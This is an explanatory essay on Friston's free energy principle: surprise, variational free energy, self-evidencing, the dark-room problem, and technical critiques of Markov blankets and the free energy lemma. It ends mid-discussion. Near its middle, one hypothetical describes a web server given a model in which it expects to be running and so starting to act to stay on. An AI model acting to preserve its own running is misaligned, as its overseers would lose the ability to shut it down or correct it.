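# Free-energy minimization, self-evidencing and the dark-room problem for artificial agents

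## Surprise, free energy and active inference

The free energy principle is the mathematical claim that anything that keeps its form over time, whether a cell, an animal or possibly a machine, can be described as minimizing a single quantity, its variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it well beyond brains. Active inference is a family of models, developed around the principle, in which an agent perceives and acts in ways that lower its free energy. Researchers use these models to describe animals and to build artificial agents.

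Free energy is a proxy for surprise. Defenders of the free-energy principle conclude that an agent that avoids surprise must behave as if it were preserving itself. Critics answer that such an agent ought to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, an objection known as the dark-room problem. Judging between these predictions requires exact definitions, because "surprise", "expect" and "energy" have technical meanings here that differ from the everyday ones.

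### Surprise and the generative model

Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation:

surprise = −ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and p(o) is its probability under the model. Surprise is measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. An observation that was certain to happen has a surprise of 0, a fair coin landing heads has 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.61.

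*The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* uses blood pressure to illustrate surprise in the technical sense. Animals survive only while their blood pressure stays within narrow bounds, and the body's pressure-sensing system "expects" readings in that range, meaning only that it treats them as highly probable. A reading outside the range is surprising even if the animal notices nothing.

Surprise is relative to a generative model, which is an agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world and body produce its observations. The model consists of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before any observation, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation o given that state.

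For example, an agent with a stomach might have a model with two hidden states, "fed" with probability 0.8 and "starving" with probability 0.2. The stomach rumbles with probability 0.1 if the agent is fed and 0.9 if it is starving. The overall probability of a rumble is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprise of a rumble is 1.35 nats. A silent stomach has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats.

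Statisticians call p(o) the model evidence, so low surprise and high evidence are the same thing. An agent that keeps its surprise low is therefore collecting evidence for its own model. If that model describes the sort of thing the agent is, the agent is collecting evidence for its own existence, which researchers call self-evidencing. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, illustrate this with a spider that knows about flies only through vibrations in its web. By acting on what it infers from the vibrations, the spider secures evidence that it is a creature that eats flies.

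### Variational free energy

With two hidden states, working out the surprise of a rumble means adding two products. Realistic models are far worse. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, considers a model with 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values. The sum then has 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. An agent that has to act this afternoon needs a substitute, and variational free energy is that substitute:

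F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) || p(s|o)]

The first term is the surprise. In the second, q(s) stands for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden states. The posterior, p(s|o), is what the agent would believe after the observation if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly to its own model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(s) is from the posterior. It is the average, weighted by q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o), and it is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So F is never smaller than surprise, and it equals surprise when the agent's beliefs match the posterior.

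The agent cannot evaluate the equation in this form, because it cannot compute the surprise. However, F also equals the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), and p(o,s) is the prior times the likelihood, both of which the agent has. The average still runs over hidden states, but the designer can choose q from a family of distributions simple enough to make the average easy to compute. Machine-learning researchers use the same method. As *Active inference* (2019) points out, −F is their "evidence lower bound", a standard training objective for generative models.

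Suppose the agent hears a rumble and does not change its mind, so that q stays at 0.8 fed and 0.2 starving. Its free energy is −(0.8 × ln 0.1 + 0.2 × ln 0.9), or 1.86. Bayes' rule would have put starving at 0.18/0.26, about 69%. Here is what happens to F under several possible beliefs, in rounded figures:

| Belief after the rumble (fed / starving) | Surprise | Divergence from the correct belief | Free energy |
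|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 (unrevised) | 1.35 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| 0.31 / 0.69 (correct) | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0 / 1 (certain of starvation) | 1.35 | 0.37 | 1.71 |

Panic is nearly as costly as denial. And the surprise column never moves.

### Perception, action and preferences

In active inference, perception is the revision of beliefs to lower free energy. It can lower this agent's free energy from 1.86 to 1.35 but no further, because the rumble has already happened and its probability under the model is fixed. For this reason, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) criticizes the common claim in the literature that minimizing free energy also minimizes surprise. When only beliefs change, the minimization lowers an upper bound on surprise but does not change the surprise itself.

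de Vries is less bothered by the gap and treats it as a cost of inference that ought to count. A model that fits the world somewhat worse, but on which the agent can reason quickly and accurately, may end up with lower free energy than a better model on which it reasons badly. For a robot with milliseconds to decide, that seems the right thing to measure.

To get below 1.35, the agent has to change what it observes, for example by eating. If its stomach then falls silent, the new observation has a surprise of 0.30, and free energy can fall that far. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that changes to internal states reduce only the divergence and actions change only the surprise. Perception and action can both lower free energy, but each also changes what the other has to do. An agent that has eaten, hears silence and still believes it is 69% likely to be starving has a free energy of 2.19, higher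 than before the meal. Its free energy reaches 0.30 only after it also updates its beliefs, to about a 97% probability of being fed.

An agent can also reduce surprise more slowly by learning, which *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists alongside perception and action. In learning, the agent adjusts the parameters of the generative model itself. If food is scarce and the stomach rumbles day after day, the agent may learn that it is usually starving. If its prior drifts to 0.2 fed and 0.8 starving, the probability of a rumble rises to 0.74 and the surprise of a rumble drops to 0.30. This is the same value a meal would have brought, even though learning has not fed the agent.

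The original 0.8 on "fed" was a problem because it served as both a forecast and a goal. Active-inference agents usually keep the goal in a separate part of the model, the prior preferences. These are a probability distribution, fixed before planning, that specifies which observations or states the agent treats as expected and therefore seeks. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) explains that this distribution replaces reward, the numerical score that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that the model gives preferred outcomes a higher probability, so reaching a goal and avoiding surprise become the same task.

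An agent uses variational free energy to score its beliefs against observations it has already received. Plans concern future observations, so the agent scores them with expected free energy, which combines how far the predicted outcomes lie from its preferences with how much information it expects to gain.

Torresan and colleagues built simulated agents that combine perception, planning and learning to navigate a small grid. At each step, the agent infers from its latest observation where it probably is. It scores every available sequence of actions by its free energy and turns the scores into probabilities, giving higher probabilities to sequences with lower free energy. For each possible next move, it then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that have that move at the current step, and it makes the move with the largest total. At regular intervals it uses its recent experience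 to correct its model of how actions change the world.

### The Markov blanket

In a simulation, the programmer sets the boundary between the agent and the world, but a theory of cells and animals needs a way to define it. The free energy principle defines it as a Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states that separates a system from its surroundings. Internal and external states are independent given the states of the blanket.

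The inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, just as the interior of a cell responds constantly to its surroundings but only through the cell's surface. Someone who knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. Influence runs in a loop from external states to sensory states, then to internal states, then to active states, and back to external states.

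In the stomach example, the agent's beliefs are internal states, the rumble is a sensory state, and the movement that brings food to the mouth is an active state. Whether the agent is really fed or starving is an external state, even though the stomach is inside the body. The boundary is statistical, and Kirchhoff and colleagues stress that it need not follow the organism's physical edge.

Their simplest case is a nonliving system, a gas in a container. The gas provides the internal states, the surrounding heat bath provides the external states, and the container can serve as the Markov blanket. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, says that the surface of a cell may count as a Markov blanket but that a candle flame cannot have one, because gas molecules streaming from its surface destroy any pattern of interactions almost at once.

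### From Helmholtz to Friston

The idea of perception as inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. *Predictions not commands* recounts his reasoning. He thought that signals from the retina could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see depth, and objects that keep their size and colour as conditions change. He concluded that the brain works out the causes of its sensations by "unconscious inference". To do this, the brain needs a generative model, which is a model of how causes produce sensations.

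Helmholtz also gave thermodynamics its concept of free energy, though according to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* he never connected the two ideas. The connection came a century later from machine learning. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) wanted a neural network to learn a generative model of patterns, but each pattern has exponentially many possible explanations. They therefore maximized "an easily computed lower bound" on the probability of the observations. This technique belongs to a family called variational Bayes, which replaces exact Bayesian calculation with a search for the best approximate belief. Friston traces variational free energy to the physicist Richard Feynman, who introduced it to solve difficult integrals in quantum physics. In its present use it is a quantity of information, so even in an example about food it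 does not refer to calories.

Friston brought these strands into neuroscience with a 2005 paper on the responses of the cerebral cortex, and later work extended the theory to include action. By 2013 he was applying it to any system, living or not, that has a Markov blanket and settles into a stable statistical pattern of behaviour.

### A principle and a modelling method

That expansion left two different things under one name. The free energy principle is a claim about all systems that persist. Earlier versions of the argument held that a system could not continue to exist if it failed to minimize free energy. In 2013, Friston reversed this, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimize it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) phrase the guiding question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They call the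 principle almost tautological and accept that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which underlies any calculation of a ball's path but does not explain how to throw one.

The qualifiers "appear" and "as if" are important in these statements. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents the principle as explaining why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that on this reading even coupled pendulums perform active inference. They call this "mere" active inference, and reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that can adjust how they are coupled to their environment. De Vries adds that the mathematics determines only how a system's internal states move, and does not require interpreting those states as beliefs about the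 outside world.

*A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* reduces active inference, as a way of building agents, to specifying a generative model and then minimizing free energy under it. The specification starts with the genes in an organism, whereas an engineer writes it for a machine. *Generalised free energy and active inference* describes the task as "specifying the right set of priors", since every constraint that a living system must satisfy has to enter the model as a prior belief. A particular model can be wrong, unlike the free energy principle itself, and Friston and colleagues say that committing to one amounts to committing to a specific, falsifiable theory.

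An engineer can reach active inference from probability theory alone, along what de Vries calls the "low road", without first accepting the physics of self-organizing systems. A robot built this way would work just as well if the argument that everything which persists minimizes free energy were flawed, and its success would not show that the argument's conclusion is true. Such robots are still fairly scarce. De Vries, who favours the approach, describes the engineering case for it as "largely unvalidated", with most of the claimed advantages demonstrated only in small-scale experiments.

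This difference matters greatly for self-preservation. The principle describes systems that already persist as tending towards their characteristic states, the ones that systems of their kind are usually in while they exist. An engineer, however, can give an agent preferences for other states. If someone wrote a strong preference for "starving" into the agent with the stomach, it would avoid food and still minimize free energy, just as the agent that eats does.

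## The argument that whatever persists must minimize surprise

An engineer who wants a machine to keep itself running has to design it to do so. Under the free energy principle, self-preservation appears to require no such design. The argument starts only from the fact that a system has lasted and concludes that the system looks as if it perceives and acts to stay as it is.

According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Friston and his colleagues began arguing in 2006 that living systems must limit their entropy. They later recast the theory as a description of randomly fluctuating systems with Markov blankets. Steps 1 to 4 below give the argument from entropy, and steps 5 to 7 give what Friston added in 2013.

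### From persistence to low surprise

1. A system that lasts keeps to a limited set of characteristic states. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, imagine innumerable copies of an agent, each a point in the space of all the states it could be in. The density of the points, p(x|m), is the probability of finding an agent of kind m in state x. If the kind is to stay the same kind, this density cannot change over time:

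   ∂p(x|m)/∂t = 0

Nearly all of the density must also lie within bounds. For example, an organism has to stay within a certain temperature range, and if it leaves that range it becomes something else, "usually a dead agent".

2. Its distribution over states therefore has low entropy. Entropy is surprise averaged over the whole distribution:

   H = −∫ p(x|m) ln p(x|m) dx

If a fish has only two states, in water 99% of the time and out of it 1%, its entropy is 0.056 nats. Its entropy would be 0.69 nats if it divided its time equally, the highest possible with two states.

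3. If the system is ergodic, entropy is also the surprise that a single system averages over time. In an ergodic system, long-run averages settle to fixed values, so the share of time it spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there at a random moment. Then, for a long enough time T:

   H = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ −ln p(x(t)|m) dt

Over 1,000 minutes, the fish spends about 990 in water, with a surprise of 0.01 nats, and 10 in the air, with a surprise of 4.61. The average is again 0.056 nats.

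4. So a system that persists keeps its average surprise low. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, which gives:

   average F ≥ average surprise = H

A system that keeps its average free energy low therefore also keeps its entropy low. Friston and Ao add that an agent has access only to its sensory states, so in practice it has to keep the surprise of its sensations low.

5. Now give the system a Markov blanket. Its state x changes according to a flow f(x), the average direction of movement from each point, plus random fluctuations ω:

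   dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The state has four parts: external states e, sensory states o, active states a and internal states i. The flow of the external and sensory states depends only on e, o and a. The flow of the active and internal states depends only on o, a and i, so external states don't affect them directly.

6. At steady state, the flow runs towards the more probable states. Random fluctuations constantly spread the system out. If the density is to stay put, the flow has to bring the system back just as fast:

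   f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p(x|m)

Here ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Γ measures the strength of the fluctuations, and R adds a circulation among states of equal probability. Friston compares the resulting motion to walking up a winding mountain path. Because surprise is −ln p, it falls as probability rises.

7. The internal and active states can then be read as inferring and acting. Friston lets each internal state stand for a belief about the external states, q(e|i), and defines a free energy:

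   F(o,a,i) = −ln p(o,a,i|m) + KL[q(e|i) || p(e|o,a,i)]

   His "free energy lemma" states that the flows of the internal and active states both descend this quantity:

   f_i = −(Γ + R)_ii ∇_i F and f_a = −(Γ + R)_aa ∇_a F

   Movement of the internal states counts as perception and movement of the active states counts as action.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, set out these equations in full and dispute several moves in steps 5 to 7. This section assumes for now that all the moves are valid.

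Friston finds the result of step 6 curious because the internal states climb a slope whose shape depends on the external states, with which they have no contact. His explanation is that the flow at any point is an average over all the external states that tend to accompany that point. If a certain pattern on a cell's surface usually occurs when food is nearby, the cell's typical response to that pattern will suit nearby food, even when there is none.

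He also thinks that almost everything qualifies. When forces act only over short distances, remote parts of a system cannot affect each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. He illustrated this by simulating a "primordial soup" of small subsystems, each with a position and an internal chemistry, that influenced only their neighbours. He then looked for a part of the soup that met his four criteria for biological self-organization: being ergodic, having a blanket, appearing to infer, and appearing to maintain itself. He reports finding one in what he describes as an arbitrary example. That supports his claim that such systems are common, but it also means that meeting the criteria tells us little about a system.

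### A cup of cold tea

The derivation requires so little that it applies even to a cup of tea that has stood on a kitchen counter since the morning. The tea's temperature stays near the kitchen's average. Draughts and sunlight push it slightly away, and it drifts back at a rate proportional to the gap, so f(x) = −kx, where x is the gap and k is a constant. Over time, its temperatures form a bell curve with variance Γ/k. The surprise of a given temperature is then kx²/2Γ plus a constant, and the slope of the surprise is kx/Γ. By step 6, the flow is −Γ times that slope, or −kx.

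This is the law of cooling we began with. If the tea's temperature has a standard deviation of one degree, a reading three degrees from the average has 4.5 nats more surprise than a reading at the average, and the surprise falls as the tea returns to its average temperature.

The tea is in equilibrium and has no circulation, so R is zero. Later versions of the principle concern systems at a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the probabilities stay fixed while energy or matter keeps flowing through, as in a living cell. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* notes that the circulating flows in such a system leave its entropy unchanged but give it a clear direction in time. These flows physically distinguish a cell from the tea, but they don't amount to having an aim, because stirred tea circulates too.

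The earlier discussion measured surprise against a generative model, which might be stored in an agent's head or a robot's memory. In steps 1 to 4, however, p(x|m) is just the distribution of time that systems of this kind spend across their possible states. Cooling determines this distribution for the tea, and step 6 then describes the cooling in terms of the distribution. Any ergodic system's average surprise, measured against its own distribution, equals its entropy, and the system does not have to do anything to bring this about.

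Whether a state is surprising therefore depends on the choice of m. A dead fish on a fishmonger's slab is always out of water, so as a dead fish it has an entropy of zero, lower than a live fish's. By the standards of a living fish, however, each minute on the slab has a surprise of 4.61 nats. Friston and Ao warn that a system can have low entropy and still be highly surprising for an agent of a given kind, if it is in states that are not characteristic of that kind. Low surprise goes with staying alive only if the chosen standard is a living fish, and that standard was itself drawn from fish that stayed alive.

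Steps 1 to 4 show that a persisting system's average surprise stays within bounds, but not that it is falling or as low as it could be, so they do not show that the system minimizes surprise. *Generalised free energy and active inference* goes further, concluding that, at any given time, all biological systems "are compelled to minimise their surprise". A bound on the average does not imply this about each moment. The fish in the example spends ten minutes out of every thousand in the air, where its surprise is highest, and its average is still 0.056.

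### Self-evidencing

The term "self-evidencing" is older than the free energy principle. In 1965, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel used it for explanations in which the event being explained is also an indispensable part of the only available evidence for the explanation. For example, someone sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, which is also the person's only evidence that there was a burglar.

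Hempel considered this kind of circle acceptable. It turns vicious only if someone questions the evidence itself. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the print, replying that there was a burglar does not help. The belief in the burglar rests on the print, so answering the neighbour requires some independent evidence.

Jakob Hohwy applied the idea to the brain in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016). On the theory he adopts, all a brain does is reduce the error in its predictions of its sensory input. Input that the brain's model explains is evidence for that model, and because Hohwy treats the agent as the model, it is also evidence that the agent exists. An agent can also act to get such input, as when a person who suspects a burglar walks to the window to look for footprints. A brain that is good at finding input it can explain gets more evidence for its own existence.

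A brain cannot check its sensory input as a whole against other evidence, as a person can check a footprint, because it would have to get outside itself to do so. Hohwy accepts that the theory therefore entails Cartesian scepticism, on which we cannot rule out that a deceiver produces everything we sense.

The same consequence weakens the link between self-evidencing and survival, because an agent can produce evidence that it is fed without being fed. In the earlier example of the agent with a stomach, a silent stomach has a surprise of 0.30 nats. A meal will silence the stomach, but so will a pill that numbs it. Either way, the agent gets the same evidence and, if it reasons correctly from its model, becomes 97% confident that it is fed. After the pill, it is wrong and goes on starving. A better model would include pills and their effects, but then the agent's survival would depend on how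 good its model is, not on self-evidencing as such.

Hohwy later argued that the free energy principle also makes norms part of what it is to exist. He wanted to explain how a purely physical system can make a mistake. Suppose a system reacts to dogs with the internal state "dog", and one day reacts to a sheep in the same way. We would like to call this an error, but someone could equally say that the state always meant "dog or sheep" and the system was right. Nothing in the system's causal workings determines which description is correct.

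His answer draws on Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to weigh evidence against prior belief. A system that minimizes free energy brings its beliefs closer to those the rule prescribes, even without knowing the correct answer in advance. He argues that because existing means minimizing free energy, what the system would do and what it should do have a common source. Free energy has to fall only on average over time, so the system can be temporarily wrong, and the sheep case can count as a real mistake.

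Even if this works, it is a norm for reasoning, by which a system that exists ought to weigh its evidence properly. It does not follow that the system ought to go on existing, or that it wants to. Hohwy separates his view from the idea that systems minimize surprise in order to achieve a known goal of survival. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, he also describes the basic notion of self-evidencing as austere and says that it is not enough to make a system conscious.

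Hohwy's *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) develops self-evidencing into a general account of human agency, covering rationality, the self, value and meaning. He takes what he calls the "high road", starting from an analysis of what it means for a self-organizing thing to exist. Like Friston, he does not treat the principle as empirically testable, and he says that it may or may not apply to a system under a given description. He also argues that value and ethics cannot arise from self-evidencing alone, although his account includes them. He deserves credit for saying this plainly, because readers might otherwise think that an analysis of existence had shown existence to be worth having.

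### A deliberate tautology

The obvious objection is that the argument is true by definition, since the things that last are those that stay in the states in which they last. Friston agrees. In a 2012 dialogue about the dark-room problem, Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss whether an agent could minimize surprise by living in the dark, and Friston replies that such agents can exist only if they can exist. "The tautology here is deliberate", he says, and he compares it to natural selection, in which a creature exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists. He says that free energy likewise characterizes the biological systems that exist, and is not a mechanism or a recipe for life.

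The comparison is fair, but it helps the principle less than it might seem to. "The fit survive" is close to empty if fitness just means survival. Evolutionary biology has content because biologists add facts that could have been otherwise: finches differ in beak size, they inherit the difference, and large beaks crack hard seeds. From these facts biologists can predict which birds will do well in a drought. The free energy principle needs similar additions before it can predict anything about a particular system, and those additions contain most of what we want to know. In the dialogue, Clark accepts that selection may have shaped everything about an agent under the constraint of minimizing free energy, but he thinks it an open question how much of the human mind the principle itself explains and how much is due to accidents of history.

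Friston's wording also shifts. Earlier in the same conversation, he sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer", which is advice that could be false. On the definitional reading, avoiding surprises cannot make anything last longer, because lasting and avoiding surprises are the same thing.

Two accounts of where the tendency comes from are also in tension. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) presents it as a result of natural selection, which favoured systems able to avoid disruptive changes of state. Hohwy says it makes no sense to claim that only some organisms evolved self-evidencing, because the term describes any self-organizing thing that exists. They can both be right only if they are talking about different things. Selection cannot have produced something that is true by definition, but it could have produced membranes, sweat glands and fear of heights,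 which bring an organism back towards its usual states or keep it from leaving them. Experiments can test how well these traits work.

### What "must" means

So when someone says that whatever persists must minimize surprise, the word "must" could be doing several jobs.

The "must" could be descriptive, as in "a bachelor must be unmarried". Whatever has survived must have mostly stayed in states in which it survives. The derivation shows this, and the more careful statements of the principle claim no more. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) states that anything at a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as" performing a basic kind of Bayesian inference. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) states that the dynamics of a system with the right partition "can always be written as" a flow that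 descends surprise. Like Friston's "appear", these phrases concern how we may describe a system that meets the conditions.

The word "must" could also state a law about what a system will do if something disturbs it. Suppose two boulders have each sat still for ten thousand years, one in a hollow and the other balanced on a ledge. They have the same record of persisting in a tiny set of states with very low entropy. If an earthquake then strikes, the boulder in the hollow rocks and settles back, while the one on the ledge falls and doesn't return.

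A law of self-preservation should distinguish a system that recovers from disturbances from one that has merely stayed put, like the boulder on the ledge. The derivation does this only by assuming that the system is at steady state. The boulder persisted for ten thousand years without ever being at steady state, so persistence alone does not justify that assumption. To get a law, we have to add an empirical claim that the particular system's dynamics bring it back, and specify after which disturbances and for how long.

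Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presents the result as a principle of least action. The principle gives the most likely path of a system's internal and active states, but only if the system is already at steady state. Observation is needed to establish whether a given animal or machine is at steady state and will remain there.

For organisms, natural selection partly supplies what is missing. The ancestors of today's bacteria went through heat, drought and starvation, and those that could not recover left fewer descendants. This is a good reason to expect a bacterium to recover from a mild heat shock, but a weaker reason to expect it to recover from something its ancestors never met. A web server that has run for six years has no such history, so it may be robust or it may just not have been disturbed.

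Finally, "must" could express a goal, as when we say that a diver must surface because she wants to breathe. Penguin Random House leans toward this reading in its description of Hohwy's book, where it explains that to be a human agent is to "actively seek out" sensory evidence for one's model of oneself and the world. Humans do seek things, but the derivation cannot show this, because it applies as readily to systems that seek nothing.

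In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains that "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence, and he argues that this equivalence "licences" us to interpret a brain's dynamics teleologically, as directed at an end. He compares this with treating the moon as a sphere, which involves no approximation if we care only about its orbit. He seems right about the mathematics, but the equivalence would license the same interpretation of the tea, and most people would want some further reason before crediting the tea with a purpose.

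To have a goal, a system would have to meet at least two conditions. It would need to use a model to choose between actions, so that changing what the model predicts changes what the system does. A thirsty animal that learns that a pool is poisoned stops drinking from it, whereas nothing comparable happens to the tea. The model would also have to favour the states in which the system keeps functioning, and be accurate enough about how to reach them. The 2019 work points towards planning by showing that expected free energy sets an upper limit on the surprise of a future state, but this result does not establish that anything inside the system calculates either quantity or acts on the answer.

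*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* remarks that things get more interesting in practice when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system that follows it. If an engineer gave the web server a model in which it expects to be running, and some way of influencing whether it runs, the server could start acting to stay on. These additions, rather than its six years of uptime, would explain the behavior.

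## Whether the mathematics supports that argument

The claim that a persisting system looks as if it perceives and acts depends on the last three of the seven steps. Between 2020 and 2022 several groups checked these steps, mostly using systems small enough to solve exactly, and found that the steps do not hold in general. Friston and his co-authors have since changed the argument. The new versions are sounder but imply less about survival.

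### Beliefs that can be arbitrarily wrong

Step 7 was Friston's free energy lemma, which states that internal and active states both move down the slope of free energy. It relies on a shortened form of step 6. In full, the flow of the internal states is:

f_i = (Γ + R)_ii ∇_i ln p(o,a,i|m) + R_io ∇_o ln p(o,a,i|m) + R_ia ∇_a ln p(o,a,i|m)

The last two terms describe circulation between the inside and the blanket. In 2013 Friston left them out, along with the matching terms for the active states. Biehl and colleagues built a four-variable system in which the omitted terms are not zero, so the shortened equations give the wrong motion. Friston's 2019 version restored the circulation between internal and active states but still omitted the sensory term, and the same counterexample refutes it.

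The lemma can fail even where the shortened equations are right. In the simplest counterexample from Biehl and colleagues, the active state a pushes the external state e with strength 1/2, and there are no other interactions. The best estimate of e is then a/4. The lemma requires a belief about e that depends only on the internal state, but the internal state here is isolated and cannot track a. If we fix the belief at zero and calculate the free energy anyway, the lemma implies that the active state returns to its average at a rate of 18/17, but the true rate is 1.

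An engineer could tolerate a 6% error, but a more serious problem arises in another of their examples, where the lemma holds. Four variables form a chain (external, sensory, active, internal), with equally strong coupling between neighbours. Given a sensory reading o, the correct belief about the external state is a bell curve centred on o/2. If o is 2, the correct centre is 1. Suppose someone interprets the internal state as encoding a belief centred on 10 instead. The divergence between the two beliefs is ½(10 − 1)², or 40.5 nats, an enormous error. The lemma's equations still hold exactly, because they involve only the slope of the divergence with respect to the active and internal states, a and i, and here that slope is zero. The motion would be exactly the same if the belief were centred on 1.

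Friston had inferred from the zero slope that the divergence was at its minimum. But a plain is flat everywhere, whatever its altitude.

Later versions attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to these versions. However, they point out that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket. The belief would therefore be the same whatever the actual internal state was, so it is unclear in what sense the actual state encodes anything.

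Friston and colleagues go further and define the belief as the correct posterior, which makes the divergence zero "by construction". But ordinary variational inference consists entirely of reducing that divergence, and here there is none to reduce. They raise this worry themselves, asking whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely paths of such a system match those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to track a moving target from noisy readings. The connection is real, but for nonlinear systems it is an approximation that holds over short intervals.

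They also observe that the set-up is symmetrical. If the labels "internal" and "external" are swapped, the external states track the internal ones, so the kitchen can be described as inferring the state of the tea just as well as the reverse.

### No contact, but still correlated

Step 5 gave the system a blanket by ruling out direct influence between the inside and the outside. The later steps also require the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the blanket's present state. Friston's papers treated this independence as a consequence of the lack of direct influence, but Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other but are still correlated at about 0.15 given the blanket's state.

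For example, suppose two colleagues never meet but read the same noticeboard every morning. Yesterday's notice promised cake, and today's is about parking. Knowing today's notice does not make their moods independent, because both colleagues still remember yesterday's.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how common exact blankets are. They studied the simplest systems that could qualify, in which every influence is linear and weak and the system may be out of equilibrium. The blanket condition holds if a certain entry of the inverse covariance matrix, H_ei, is zero. To second order in the couplings C, with fluctuations of strength σ²:

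H_ei = −(1/4σ²)(C_eo C_ioᵀ + C_ea C_iaᵀ)

Here C_eo is the influence of sensory states on external states, C_io is their influence on internal states, and so on. Internal and external states therefore remain dependent whenever one blanket state influences both, as in the noticeboard example, unless the terms happen to cancel. The effect is tiny when the couplings are weak. With couplings of 0.1, each product adds a correlation of about 0.0025, so a defender can reasonably call the blanket approximate.

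The condition on circulation is harder to justify. To express the system's average motion as a slope of free energy, the derivation requires R to have no terms linking the outside, the inside and the two parts of the blanket. Even at first order, those terms include the direct effects of active states on the world and of sensory states on the interior. Removing them leaves the chain from the previous example, with equal pull in both directions. Living things seldom interact this way; a cat and a mouse, for example, affect each other differently.

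Friston and colleagues allow circulation between active and internal states and between external and sensory states, but not between one pair and the other. Aguilera and colleagues also considered a condition of this kind and found similar problems. Their results are for weakly coupled linear systems. They doubt that strongly coupled or nonlinear systems avoid these problems, but leave open whether some do.

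### Average motion and actual motion

If a system meets all these conditions, its free-energy slope gives an average flow across many copies of the system that share the same blanket state. The original argument used this average to describe how the most likely state changes over time, which is a different quantity. For example, the average velocity of the cars on a busy roundabout is about zero, even though they are all moving.

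Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow, taken at a fixed blanket state, points away from it. In their simulations, the path predicted from the average flow diverged from the true one even with very small fluctuations. For weakly coupled systems that do satisfy the circulation condition, the formula predicts to first order that the most likely external state will not move, but it does.

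In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr had by then weakened their claim, saying that the Bayesian interpretation emerges "only in expectation". They compare this to neuroscientists averaging many brain responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply that, similarly, a population may maximize fitness on average, but this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's history. Their spiral example also shows that the average flow can give the wrong direction, so the weaker claim does not establish that a system descends free energy even on average.

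Two published comments defend the principle. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepts that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argues that the critics misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) grants that the derivations at issue are largely correct and that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems. It denies that this is fatal to the principle and conjectures that a path-based version would restore its explanatory power.

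### From a model's blanket to a boundary in the world

In statistics, a Markov blanket belongs to a model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the term for a set of variables that, once known, makes the rest of the model irrelevant for predicting some variable of interest. In a model where rain wets the pavement and wet pavement makes people slip, the state of the pavement is a blanket between rain and slipping. Nobody takes it for a physical boundary like an organism's skin. If the modeller then adds the fact that people run when it rains, the state of the pavement alone is no longer a blanket, even though the street itself is the same.

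Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the free-energy literature treats this kind of blanket as a boundary through which a real system senses and acts. Conditional independence in a model does not establish such a boundary. A researcher must also show that influence in the world runs through the blanket variables, and justify choosing them. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) call the move "the Markov blanket trick" and argue that a researcher who draws the boundary afterwards can redescribe almost any dynamics as inference.

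*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) quantifies this objection using a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for raw material and die. If any simple system has a Markov blanket, these spots look like good candidates. Pearson used about 96,000 observations of individual spots to measure how much information a spot's interior carries about the ring just outside it, and to test whether variables at the spot's edge account for that information.

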